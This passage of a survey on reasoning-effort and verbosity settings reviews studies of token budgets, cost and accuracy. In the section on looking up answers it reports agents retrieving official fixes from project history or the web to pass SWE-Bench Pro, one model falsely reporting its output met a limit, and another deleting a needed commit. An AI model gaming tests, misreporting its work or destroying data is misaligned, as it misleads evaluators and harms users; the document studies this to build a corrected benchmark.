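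Inkling's training broadly resembles DeepSeek's. It began with fine-tuning on synthetic examples from other models, and most of the computing after that went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, according to Raschka. For each attempt, Thinking Machines put an effort level in the system message and adjusted the penalty per token to match. Raschka guesses that the reward is the answer's score minus a penalty per token that falls as effort rises. Thinking Machines hasn't disclosed the formula, so nobody outside the company can repeat DeepSeek's derivation for Inkling and predict whether the length of its reasoning should rise in a straight line.

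According to the documentation, higher values "generally encourage more reasoning" but don't guarantee a longer or more accurate response on every sample. The company advises developers to try several values on their own task before picking one.

It also points out that the effort value and the maximum number of output tokens are independent settings. Setting the maximum too low can spoil a test of the dial, because the software will cut off the longest responses and length will appear to level off at the top effort settings when the model would have continued.

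### Does length rise at every level?

Changing the effort setting can also have almost no effect. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran OpenAI's downloadable models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on 448 problems in six tasks. The tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations such as who is taller than whom, and making intuitive judgments about causes. The researchers turned off random token choice, so each model gave one fixed response per problem and setting.

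Hu and Wang divided the average number of reasoning tokens at high effort by the average at low effort. On both arithmetic tasks the ratio was about 1.0 for both models, so the setting had almost no effect. The differences between effort levels were larger on tasks that took more reasoning to begin with, such as the consistency and relational problems, but they were still small compared with the roughly tenfold differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit on reasoning, and that training has already fixed how much reasoning each problem gets below that limit.

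The arithmetic result is real, but it comes from very easy problems. The sums had two or three numbers of one or two digits, which leave nothing to work out after a few steps. DeepSeek's derivation would predict the same result without any upper limit. If the benefit of further tokens falls off almost immediately (a very small s_x), lowering the penalty on tokens adds hardly any. Raschka points to other results in which the gpt-oss models' responses did get longer as effort increased. Whether a dial appears to work on a given model can therefore depend on the tasks in the test.

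On a harder task, reasoning length rose reliably with effort. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at two to five effort levels each, for a total of 21 settings. The models had to settle a disagreement about an ambiguous word. In one example, an assistant proposes raising a drug dose from 20 mg to 25 mg and calls 20 mg the "previous" dose, to return to if the patient has side effects. A grader objects because the patient's record lists 15 mg under "previous dose". The model has to decide whether the grader is right.

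Each setting had 600 trials. The average number of reasoning tokens rose at 14 of the 15 steps between neighboring levels of the same model. The exception was the step from minimal to low in Gemini 3 Flash, where Google reported no reasoning tokens at either level.

This is good evidence that higher settings produce more reasoning on average, though some of the steps were easy to pass. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had a setting with reasoning turned off, and almost any dial would show an increase from no reasoning to some. The result is weaker evidence about amounts. GPT-5.2 used about 7,700 reasoning tokens per trial at its highest setting, and Gemini 3 Flash used about 1,100 at medium, but a user could not have predicted those figures from the names of the settings. Averages over 600 trials can also hide individual problems on which a higher setting produced less reasoning.

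### Asking for a percentage

Since the same effort value gives such different lengths on different problems, a dial might do better to promise a proportion. Kleinman and colleagues trained models to do this with percentages from 20 to 100. For each problem and percentage, the model made 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and its length met the condition

$$\ell < 2.5\, r\, \bar{\ell}$$

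where r is the percentage written as a fraction and ℓ̄ is the average length of the correct attempts. All other attempts earned nothing. At 100%, a correct attempt could be up to two and a half times as long as the average. At 40% it had to be shorter than average, and at 20% less than half the average.

The average comes from the model's current attempts at the same problem, so harder problems get a larger allowance without anyone estimating their difficulty. The allowance shrinks as the model learns to solve the problem in fewer tokens. The researchers trained models of four sizes on about 40,000 mathematics problems. After training, the models used more tokens overall when given a higher percentage, including on law-school admission questions and other subjects that weren't in the training data.

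The percentages weren't accurate at first. On a puzzle about redistributing gold coins, one model used 1,183 tokens at 100% and 224 at 50%, which is 19% of the full length. This compares only one response at each setting, but the training didn't require responses at 50% to be half as long. The reward sets an upper limit on length and doesn't penalize correct answers for being much shorter.

To correct the scale, the researchers measured how long the reasoning was at each requested percentage on 45 problems, 15 from each of three mathematics benchmarks. They used the resulting curve to convert requests on new problems into the percentages to put in the prompt. The average error was 11% of the full-effort length, and requests typically missed by about that share whether the problem took a few hundred tokens or many thousands. Jin and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to steering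 vectors. It worked here because higher percentages already mostly produced longer reasoning.

The paper also shows how sensitive training can be to the size of the penalty on tokens. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the percentage with a number of points from 1 to 5 and told the model that a correct answer would earn that many. With the relative limit as the reward, more points led to longer reasoning, so the wording of the dial didn't matter. They then tried a simple penalty per token that shrank as the points rose. When the penalty for 1,000 tokens was 0.1 of the reward for a correct answer at one point and 0.02 at five, the model learned to reason more briefly, but for the same length at every setting. With a penalty ten times larger, length varied with the points, but only within a narrow range and below 2,000 tokens on every test set.

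These experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and a larger one might learn from a weaker signal. But they show that a length penalty that varies with the setting can shorten reasoning without giving users any control over its length. Developers who use DeepSeek's formula would need to choose k₀ and τ to avoid this.

### Asking for a number of tokens

Users can also write a token budget into an ordinary prompt, even if the model has no special training to follow one. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two of Alibaba's downloadable Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning to 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on grade-school word problems. The table shows their average token use over five runs.

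| Requested tokens | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Both models reasoned at greater length when the requested token budget was larger, but the length varied far less than requested. Quadrupling the budget made the reasoning 1.7 times as long in the smaller model and 1.4 times as long in the larger one. Between the lowest and highest budgets, each extra token added about 0.4 tokens of reasoning in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger. The targeting error, averaged over the three budgets, was a little over 200 tokens for both models.

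Verma concludes that the length moved toward a value set by the problem and that the request didn't control it. This is a bit harsh for the largest budget, 1,024 tokens, because the prompt asked the model only to stay under it, and the average of 735 tokens did. A person who had solved the problem would stop there too. The failure is clearer with the 256-token budget, which Qwen3-8B exceeded on 82.5% of the problems. It exceeded even the 1,024-token budget on 15.7%. A user who needs a firm limit can't rely on the request, and Verma recommends enforcing one in software.

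Prompts that ask a model to limit its reasoning work no better with larger budgets. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave programming tasks to seven open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They allowed 32,000 output tokens per response, and in one condition the prompt told the model to use no more than 8,000 of them for reasoning. Only OLMo3-7B responded strongly, with the share of its responses that exceeded 8,000 reasoning tokens falling from 36% to 22%. Most of the others changed much less, and OpenReason-7B exceeded the limit more often with the instruction than without it.

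Many of the longest responses had stopped making progress. Of those that used all 32,000 tokens while still reasoning, 94% contained a loop, with the same passage repeating at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. A sentence about budgets in the prompt probably can't do much to help a model once it is looping.

Prompts without a number sometimes worked better. One asked the models to skip step-by-step reasoning and briefly consider the inputs, outputs, edge cases and design. With it, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that ran out of tokens during reasoning fell from 21.4% to 3.6%. But all four wordings the researchers tried made OpenReason-7B run out of tokens more often.

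### Enforced budgets

Software can enforce a reasoning budget that a model would otherwise exceed. Reasoning models usually mark the end of their reasoning with a special token before they start the answer. The software counts tokens as the model generates them and inserts that special token if the reasoning reaches the limit. The model then continues as if it had finished reasoning. This method leaves room for an answer, whereas an ordinary cap on output can stop a response before it gets to one.

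Twist and colleagues tried limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. The reasoning section cannot exceed the limit, whatever the model or task, so the method also stops loops. At the limits that gave the best results, average output fell from roughly 15,000 to 7,900 tokens for Llama-R1-8B and from roughly 20,000 to 13,000 for CodeReason-7B. However, Twist and colleagues note that a model with its reasoning section turned off can still write something like reasoning in its answer, which the limit does not cover.

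Software can also enforce a minimum length. In a method called S1, which Kleinman and colleagues used for comparison, the software adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to finish too early, up to 100 times in their tests. This raises the token count but can't ensure that the extra tokens contain useful reasoning.

A firm maximum also doesn't predict the average length. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mid-Think* with Qwen3-14B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Their averages count the answer as well as the reasoning, so the first two are above their limits.

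| Limit on reasoning | Average total length | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,673 | |
| 3,000 | 3,315 | +642 |
| 4,000 | 3,793 | +478 |
| 5,000 | 4,136 | +343 |
| no limit | 4,904 | +768 |

Each extra 1,000 tokens of allowance adds less to the average length of reasoning than the one before, because the model finishes more problems before it reaches the limit. A developer who wants a certain average length has to measure how length changes with the allowance, just as with a learned dial.

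Yang and colleagues also let the model finish its reasoning, kept only the first 10%, 20% or some other share, and had the model answer from there. This sets the relative length of the reasoning exactly on every problem, but it is useful only for research, since the model has to generate all of the reasoning before the software can cut it.

A learned setting and an enforced limit can also work together. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the user picks a regular or medium-effort mode, which affects how the model uses its tokens, and can add a token limit in either mode. According to Raschka, the software first prompts the model to finish near the limit, then closes the reasoning section itself if the model doesn't.

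Yang and colleagues' own method, Mid-Think, aims to add a middle setting to models whose reasoning can only be switched on or off. Qwen3 models normally open their reasoning with the word "Okay". To turn reasoning off, software inserts an empty reasoning section, and the model goes straight to its answer. Mid-Think inserts the empty section and then opens a new one that starts with "Okay". With these conflicting cues, Qwen3-14B averaged 2,589 tokens on MATH500, compared with 899 with reasoning off and 4,904 with it on. When told in words to keep its output short, the model averaged 3,131 tokens.

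The result depends heavily on which word is used. Using "We" instead of "Okay" with the smaller Qwen3-8B cut the average from 2,753 tokens to 1,104, barely more than with reasoning off. "We" did work for a model whose training examples began with "We need".

The middle setting also doesn't reliably produce reasoning halfway in length between "off" and "on". For Qwen3-14B, the length was 42% of the way from "off" to "on" on mathematics, but only 19% of the way on programming problems. Among the other models tested on mathematics, the figure ranged from 29%, for a small DeepSeek model trained to imitate R1, to 77%, for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't produce an arbitrary level, such as a tenth or seven-tenths of full reasoning.

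## Reasoning effort, success and cost

Longer reasoning is worth paying for only if the model then gets more tasks right.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested this on eight models: the sol, terra and luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and four models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Each model had three to five effort levels. The researchers changed only the level and kept the tasks, prompts and scaffolds the same.

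Two of the study's four benchmarks require a single response per question. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times at every level. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts each. In the other two, the model works as an agent, running commands over many turns. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro tasks involve fixing real software projects, and the researchers used a sample of 44. Agent runs are expensive, so each model got only one run per task at each level. Even so, the study used about $14,000 of computing at the providers' prices.

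The table shows the percentage of attempts or tasks that GPT-5.6-sol got right. The last row uses a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, explained below.

| Benchmark | none | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

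For this model, most of the benefit came from turning reasoning on. Other models gained more from the higher levels. GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest of the three versions, scored 75.7% on AIME at low and 96.7% at xhigh. Seven of the eight models did better on AIME at their highest level than at their lowest level with reasoning on. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell from 96.3% to 95.3%.

On Terminal-Bench, six of the eight models improved between those two levels. GLM-5.2 stayed the same, and Kimi K3 fell from 77.5% to 73.0%. Inkling did best with reasoning off, solving 42.7% of the tasks against 37.1% at max. Each figure comes from one run of 89 tasks and has a margin of error of about eight to ten percentage points, so the smaller reversals mean little.

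### Tasks lost at a higher level

GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. It failed eight tasks at xhigh that it had solved at high, and solved five that it had failed at high. A model can also fail tasks it previously solved when its total rises. When Inkling's effort went from low to medium on GPQA, the number of questions it solved at least once in four attempts rose by 16, but it failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest.

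Some gains and losses of this kind will happen by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either of two effort levels and runs once at each, it will succeed at the lower level and fail at the higher one 16% of the time, even though effort makes no difference. GPT-5.6-sol's eight losses and five gains are consistent with chance. If each of the 13 tasks had been equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time.

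Sun and colleagues checked this on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks whose developers had published four runs per task at each effort level. Five of the eight models had usable results. A task counted as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four runs at the higher one. Each model still lost at least one task at every step between neighboring levels. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh, so its total fell from 90 to 85. But Sun and colleagues say these reversals were about as frequent as chance would produce, and they don't claim that higher effort lowered a model's odds on any particular task.

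This leaves no good evidence that extra effort makes a model worse at specific tasks. A single run at xhigh may still fail where a run at low would have succeeded, but one run at low may also fail where another succeeds.

### What the extra effort costs

The evidence on cost is firmer. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not produce more successes. The cost of these tasks still rose at higher levels, in the most extreme case to 42 times the cost at the lowest level. It should have stayed roughly flat if models eased off on easy tasks.

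More typical increases were between two and six times. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The increase came partly from longer reasoning at each step and partly from more steps, as the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. An agent normally rereads the whole history of its work at every call, and the provider charges for that input. GPT-5.6-sol's input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

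The result was the same on DeepSWE, which had four runs per task. The average cost of the always-solved tasks rose with each increase in effort level for all five models. From low to xhigh, it rose about fourfold for GPT-5.6-sol and fivefold for Claude Sonnet 5.

Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. In one agent comparison, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much at "none" as at "low" on tasks it solved at both settings. The "none" setting did remove the reasoning tokens, but the agent made 21.5 model calls per task instead of 5.4, and rereading the history cost more than the reasoning would have.

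Small differences in cost need more caution. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly set to "high" with the same model when the setting was omitted, which should also give high according to Anthropic's documentation. Over 150 calls each on the same AIME problems, the explicit setting cost 8.0 cents per call and the default 7.0 cents, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of problems. Accuracy was nearly the same, with 139 correct answers against 137. The two requests may not be equivalent, or their order may have affected the cost, because the explicit call always came first in the queue. Either way, a 15% gap can appear between supposedly identical settings, so a similar gap between medium and high is weak evidence that the effort level changes cost.

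Moon also found that a developer who omits the setting gets medium effort on GPT-5.6 and high effort on Claude Fable 5.

### Looking up the answer

Effort also changed how the agents worked. SWE-Bench Pro uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the project's history in the original test environment could still contain the fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

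In one task from a library catalog project, the model with reasoning off worked out the fix from the bug report and the code. This took 15 calls and cost $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it over its own file. It ran the official tests, confirmed that its file was identical to the official one, and submitted it. The benchmark scored both runs as successes, but the second cost $1.00.

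In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, a researcher at the coding company Cursor, had reported the same problem with another model. At max effort, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful SWE-Bench Pro solutions retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Sun and colleagues followed Jain's method to build a corrected benchmark with the same 44 tasks but no project history. It also blocks network access except to approved sources of software packages. The Center for AI Safety describes similar repairs in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and warns that the official versions may still be open to the same exploits.

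At their highest effort level, all eight models solved fewer tasks on the corrected version, by 11 to 30 percentage points. The correction also changes how much raising the effort level seems to help. The table shows how many of the 44 tasks each model solved at its lowest level with reasoning and at its highest level.

| Model | Original, lowest → highest | Corrected, lowest → highest |
|---|---|---|
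| GPT-5.6-luna | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |

On the original benchmark, models solved an average of 11.4 more tasks at the highest effort level than at the lowest, compared with 3.6 more on the corrected benchmark. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit of effort disappeared once the models could no longer look up the answers. With 44 tasks and one run each, the figures for individual models are rough, but the gain shrank for all eight.

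The models still looked for existing solutions after the history was removed. GPT-5.6-sol tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, although network restrictions blocked it. Users can expect more reasoning from the effort label, but it doesn't indicate that the model will also be more likely to search for existing solutions. That tendency would be unwelcome to anyone running a test, though some users would like it.

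Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label each step in a sample of runs from a list of agent behaviors, then counted the checking steps, such as planning a check or comparing a result with the expected one. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, the average count rose for all eight models, both on tasks they solved at both effort levels compared and on tasks they failed at both. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both levels, its count rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

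More checking doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. In a terminal task about DNA design, GPT-5.6-sol reported in its highest-effort run that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's check of that limit. The low-effort run passed. In a task about removing secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at max effort but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit it needed to keep. These are single runs, so they don't show how often checking fails in these ways.

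### Starting low and trying again

If most tasks don't need high effort, a user would like to know in advance which ones do. Sun and colleagues asked the models to choose an effort level from the task description alone. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

The researchers then considered a simple policy they call naïve laddering. The model first attempts the task at its lowest effort level that includes reasoning. If the result fails an outside check, the model starts from scratch at its highest level. They calculated from their existing runs how this policy would have done, counting the cost of both attempts when there were two.

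Laddering matched or beat constant use of the highest level on every model and benchmark. This was almost guaranteed, because laddering keeps every success from the low-effort run and adds any from the high-effort run, so the savings are more informative. Laddering cut the median model's cost by 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, four models became cheaper and four more expensive. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost 88% more because so many of its first attempts failed.

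Some of the added success comes simply from having a second try. On DeepSWE, the researchers compared laddering with two tries at the same level. The results for GPT-5.6-sol were:

| Attempts | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Laddering got most of the benefit of two xhigh attempts for less than two-thirds of the price. A user who cares only about success would still do better with the two xhigh attempts.

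The policy requires a reliable way to tell whether the first attempt worked. On AIME and GPQA, the researchers had an answer key, which a person with a new mathematics problem doesn't have. A programming team with thorough tests can check more reliably. The model's own judgment is a poor substitute, as the DNA task shows. The second attempt also has to start from the original state. This is easy to arrange with a copy of a code repository, but the agent can't take back an email it has already sent.

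### Results from other tests

A navigation test shows the clearest gain from higher effort. *MINE ODYSSEY* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) put models into Minecraft reconstructions of real places, such as Buckingham Palace and Midtown Manhattan, and asked them to visit a list of locations in order. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.0% of the 180 tasks at low effort, 39.4% at medium, 44.4% at high and 50.6% at max. As effort rose, the average distance it traveled fell from 4,454 blocks to 2,020, while the number of decisions it made rose by only about a tenth. On this test, more reasoning seems to have replaced some of the trial and error, the reverse of what happened with GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro.

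Raising effort can also sharply lower a model's success rate when another resource runs out. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 600 computer-use tasks in which other agents give the model outdated or contradictory information. Raising effort from low to high significantly improved five of the ten models tested at both levels, left four about the same and harmed Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%.

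The tasks allowed 20 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps on 39% of tasks at low effort and 89% at high effort, which Lai and colleagues attribute to repetitive loops of reasoning and tool use. When they allowed 40 steps, its high-effort score recovered from 3.0% to 13.0%, though it still ran out on 44% of tasks. The fall from 13.5% to 3.0% therefore depends on the limit as much as on the effort setting. The limit also held back other models at high effort. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score barely changed across effort levels with 20 steps, but raising the limit to 40 increased its high-effort score from 20.3% to 27.2%. These results don't show how low effort would have done with 40 steps.

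At the top of the effort scale, the changes in accuracy are often small. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) lists seven steps up to a model's top or near-top setting. Accuracy rose in five and fell in two. GPT-5.2 lost 0.5 points on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench between medium and xhigh, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on GPQA between high and max. Wani and colleagues suggest that the models were overthinking. They may be right, but 1.7 points on GPQA is only about three questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 2.4 points on a harder exam from the same step.

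Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to xhigh improved its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.5 points, but took nearly six times as many tokens, by Wani and colleagues' efficiency figures. On AIME 2025, the score rose by 2.3 points and the model used a little over twice as many tokens. They conclude that extra effort helps more when each step of an answer depends on the one before than when the model mainly has to recall a fact. This fits their data, although strong models already score so high on some of these benchmarks that they have little room to improve.

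### Ceiling or multiplier?

Hu and Wang interpret the effort setting as a ceiling on reasoning, while Sun and colleagues conclude that it behaves "more like a fixed multiplier on computation". Raising a ceiling should make no difference to a problem that the model already solves well below the limit, whereas raising a fixed multiplier should lengthen the reasoning on every problem by the same factor.

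Hu and Wang compared the length of the models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. Their main result was a correlation of about 0.89 across the six kinds of task, at low, medium and high effort. This doesn't show whether the effort setting acts as a multiplier on reasoning length or a ceiling, because multiplying every length by the same number would leave the correlation unchanged. The case for a ceiling rests on the token counts, which barely changed between effort levels on simple arithmetic. Hu and Wang also point out that they tested only one family of models.

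They also found little effect on accuracy, but the effect depends on the problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, one of the same two models, on 160 puzzles. On the third of the puzzles that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% at low effort to 69.2% at high. On the easiest third, high effort had no advantage. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, likewise found that both gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium.

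The evidence for a multiplier is indirect, because Sun and colleagues measured the cost of whole runs, which includes rereading the history and taking more steps. The factor also varies between benchmarks. From low to xhigh effort, the cost of tasks that GPT-5.6-sol always solved rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and 4.5-fold on SWE-Bench Pro. Their figures do show that these models don't reduce their effort on tasks they could solve with less.

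The two findings are compatible because "easy" means different things in them. Unlike a two-digit sum, a terminal task that a model solves at every effort level still leaves plenty of room for another check or approach. A length penalty like DeepSeek's could therefore produce both results. Neither study tested the other's models or tasks. A simple way to test the multiplier reading would be to give GPT-5.6-sol the two-digit sums at low and xhigh. If the multiplier is fixed, even those answers should be several times as long at xhigh.

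## Length and reading level

Reasoning length and answer length are separate, and some products have a dial for each. Tests of answer length and reading level, like tests of reasoning effort, mostly don't need a judge model.

### OpenAI's verbosity setting

OpenAI added a verbosity setting in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), it steers the default length of answers and can be set to low, medium (the default) or high, but explicit instructions override it. If a developer asks for a five-paragraph essay, the model should write five paragraphs at every level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. On a help page, OpenAI adds that the setting influences the level of detail but imposes no hard limit.

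Verbosity is meant to be independent of reasoning effort, so a developer can ask for long reasoning and a short answer, or the reverse. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 on 46 problems from South Korea's university entrance exam at every combination of four effort levels and three verbosity levels. Raising effort from minimal to high improved the score from 82.6 to 100, while raising verbosity barely changed it. This is a good sign, since the length of an explanation shouldn't affect whether the answer is correct.

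The exam is a poor test of length, though, because the prompt included instructions to show the work and finish with the answer in a fixed format, and such instructions can override the setting. Pyeon and colleagues don't report answer lengths at each verbosity level. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published such a measurement for GPT-5 or any later model.

That leaves OpenAI's own examples, including one in which GPT-5 explains at each level why the sky is blue. The low answer has 87 words. The medium answer adds a formula and a bulleted list but has only 95 words. The high answer has about 260 and also covers haze, polarized sunglasses and the skies of Mars.

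OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* gives token counts for two requests to the smaller GPT-5 mini, one for a poem about a boy and his first dog and one for a program that sorts a million random numbers. The table also lists the number of words in each poem.

| | low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, output tokens | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| Poem, words | about 190 | about 430 | about 740 |
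| Program, output tokens | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

The token counts seem to include hidden reasoning, because a poem of 190 words would normally take only about 250 tokens. Subtracting a normal number of tokens for the words leaves roughly 300 at every level, as expected if verbosity doesn't affect reasoning. The poem became about four times as long, while the token counts only a little more than doubled.

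All of these examples are in the right order, but with only one response per level, they can't support OpenAI's conclusion that the setting "reliably scales" length and depth. The size of each increase is also hard to predict. Almost all of the increase in the sky answers came at the second step, while the poem grew by a few hundred words at each step.

In the sorting program, the dial changed the features as well as the length. The low version is 14 lines long. The medium version checks that the numbers are in order and fixes the random seed, so it generates the same "random" numbers on every run. The high version has command-line options and a choice of two sorting methods.

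The levels may not be evenly spaced. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user reports that low had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. According to an unofficial reply, the level reaches the model as a number from 1 to 10, with 1 for low, 2 for medium and 5 for high. If this is right, the step from medium to high is three times the step from low to medium, which would fit the sky answers better than the poems.

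The same verbosity level also may not produce the same length on a newer model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes that model as more concise by default than GPT-5.5 and warns that an old instruction such as "Be concise" may now make answers too short. It recommends using the verbosity setting for the general level of detail and the prompt for anything specific, such as which facts a short answer must keep. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed, formatted responses. It offers prompt text to counter this but gives no advice on the verbosity setting.

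### Five levels of complexity

A complexity slider has to change several things at once. Panigrahi and August built one with five positions, and 16 people, most with a science background, used it to read about unfamiliar subjects. When they lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. Ten said the levels needed to be more distinct.

In the test on 98 scientific questions, each model received an expert's answer and a single prompt asking for five versions of it, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The researchers measured jargon, length in characters, and the number of separate facts. They used GPT-4.1 to identify the facts, so that count depends on a model's judgment, which they checked by hand on 25 examples.

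The table shows the share of questions on which each measure rose at all four steps.

| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

Length nearly always rose as it should, but the other two measures often didn't. GPT-5.1 increased the number of facts on 71% to 84% of questions at each step, but it did so at all four steps on only 32%. Requiring a rise at every step is a strict standard, since losing one fact out of fifty counts as a failure. Panigrahi and August acknowledge that they don't know how large a difference has to be before a reader notices it.

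The models did best at the first step, from a college student to a junior PhD student, where jargon rose on 88% to 100% of the questions. At the last step, from a postdoc to a senior researcher, it rose on only 28% to 77%. The labels are probably part of the reason, because a senior researcher has no obvious reason to want more jargon than a postdoc.

Panigrahi and August therefore tried labels that were further apart: child, teenager, college student, graduate student and expert. With these labels, jargon rose at every step on a larger share of questions for all five models, ranging from 18% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. All three measures rose together on 11% to 34% of the questions. The last two steps still did worse than the first, but a developer could evidently improve a slider like this a lot just by choosing better labels.

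A longer version can even be easier to read. In one pair of texts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the level 4 version was longer than the level 3 one but had less jargon and fewer facts, because the model used the extra space to explain the term "meta-reason" in simple words. A tester who measured only length would have counted this as a success.

### Changing one quality and leaving the rest alone

Chang and colleagues tested whether a model can change some qualities of a text without changing others. They measured reading difficulty, length, vocabulary variety and formality, and scored formality from the mix of parts of speech.

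The researchers constructed their own requests instead of taking them from real chats, because people often ask for a text that is more formal and longer but seldom for one that is more formal and shorter. To cover both equally, they weighted the source texts to spread them evenly over the four scales. For each text, they picked three of the four qualities at random and set targets between 0.1 and 0.7 above or below the starting values. The 64 texts, with 32 goals each, gave 2,048 requests.

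The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini; several versions of Meta's Llama 3; Alibaba's Qwen3; and small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. All date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current models.

Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, had a median steering error (the distance between the rewrite and the target) of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a randomly chosen point. Larger models came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, improved much less. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, also from Llama 3.3, which means a rewrite moves slightly farther in unrequested directions than in the requested one.

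Some of that sideways movement may come from changing the requested attributes in the wrong proportions, not from side effects. A narrower comparison gives clearer evidence of side effects. When a prompt asked Llama 3.3 to change reading difficulty and didn't mention formality, harder rewrites also tended to be more formal. The median steering error was 0.535 for requests that went against this pattern, such as harder but less formal, and 0.404 for requests that followed it.

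The researchers tried several prompts on the small Llama 3.1, but better prompts fixed only part of the problem. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added specific advice on how to make each change and removed the line telling the model to change nothing else, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt.

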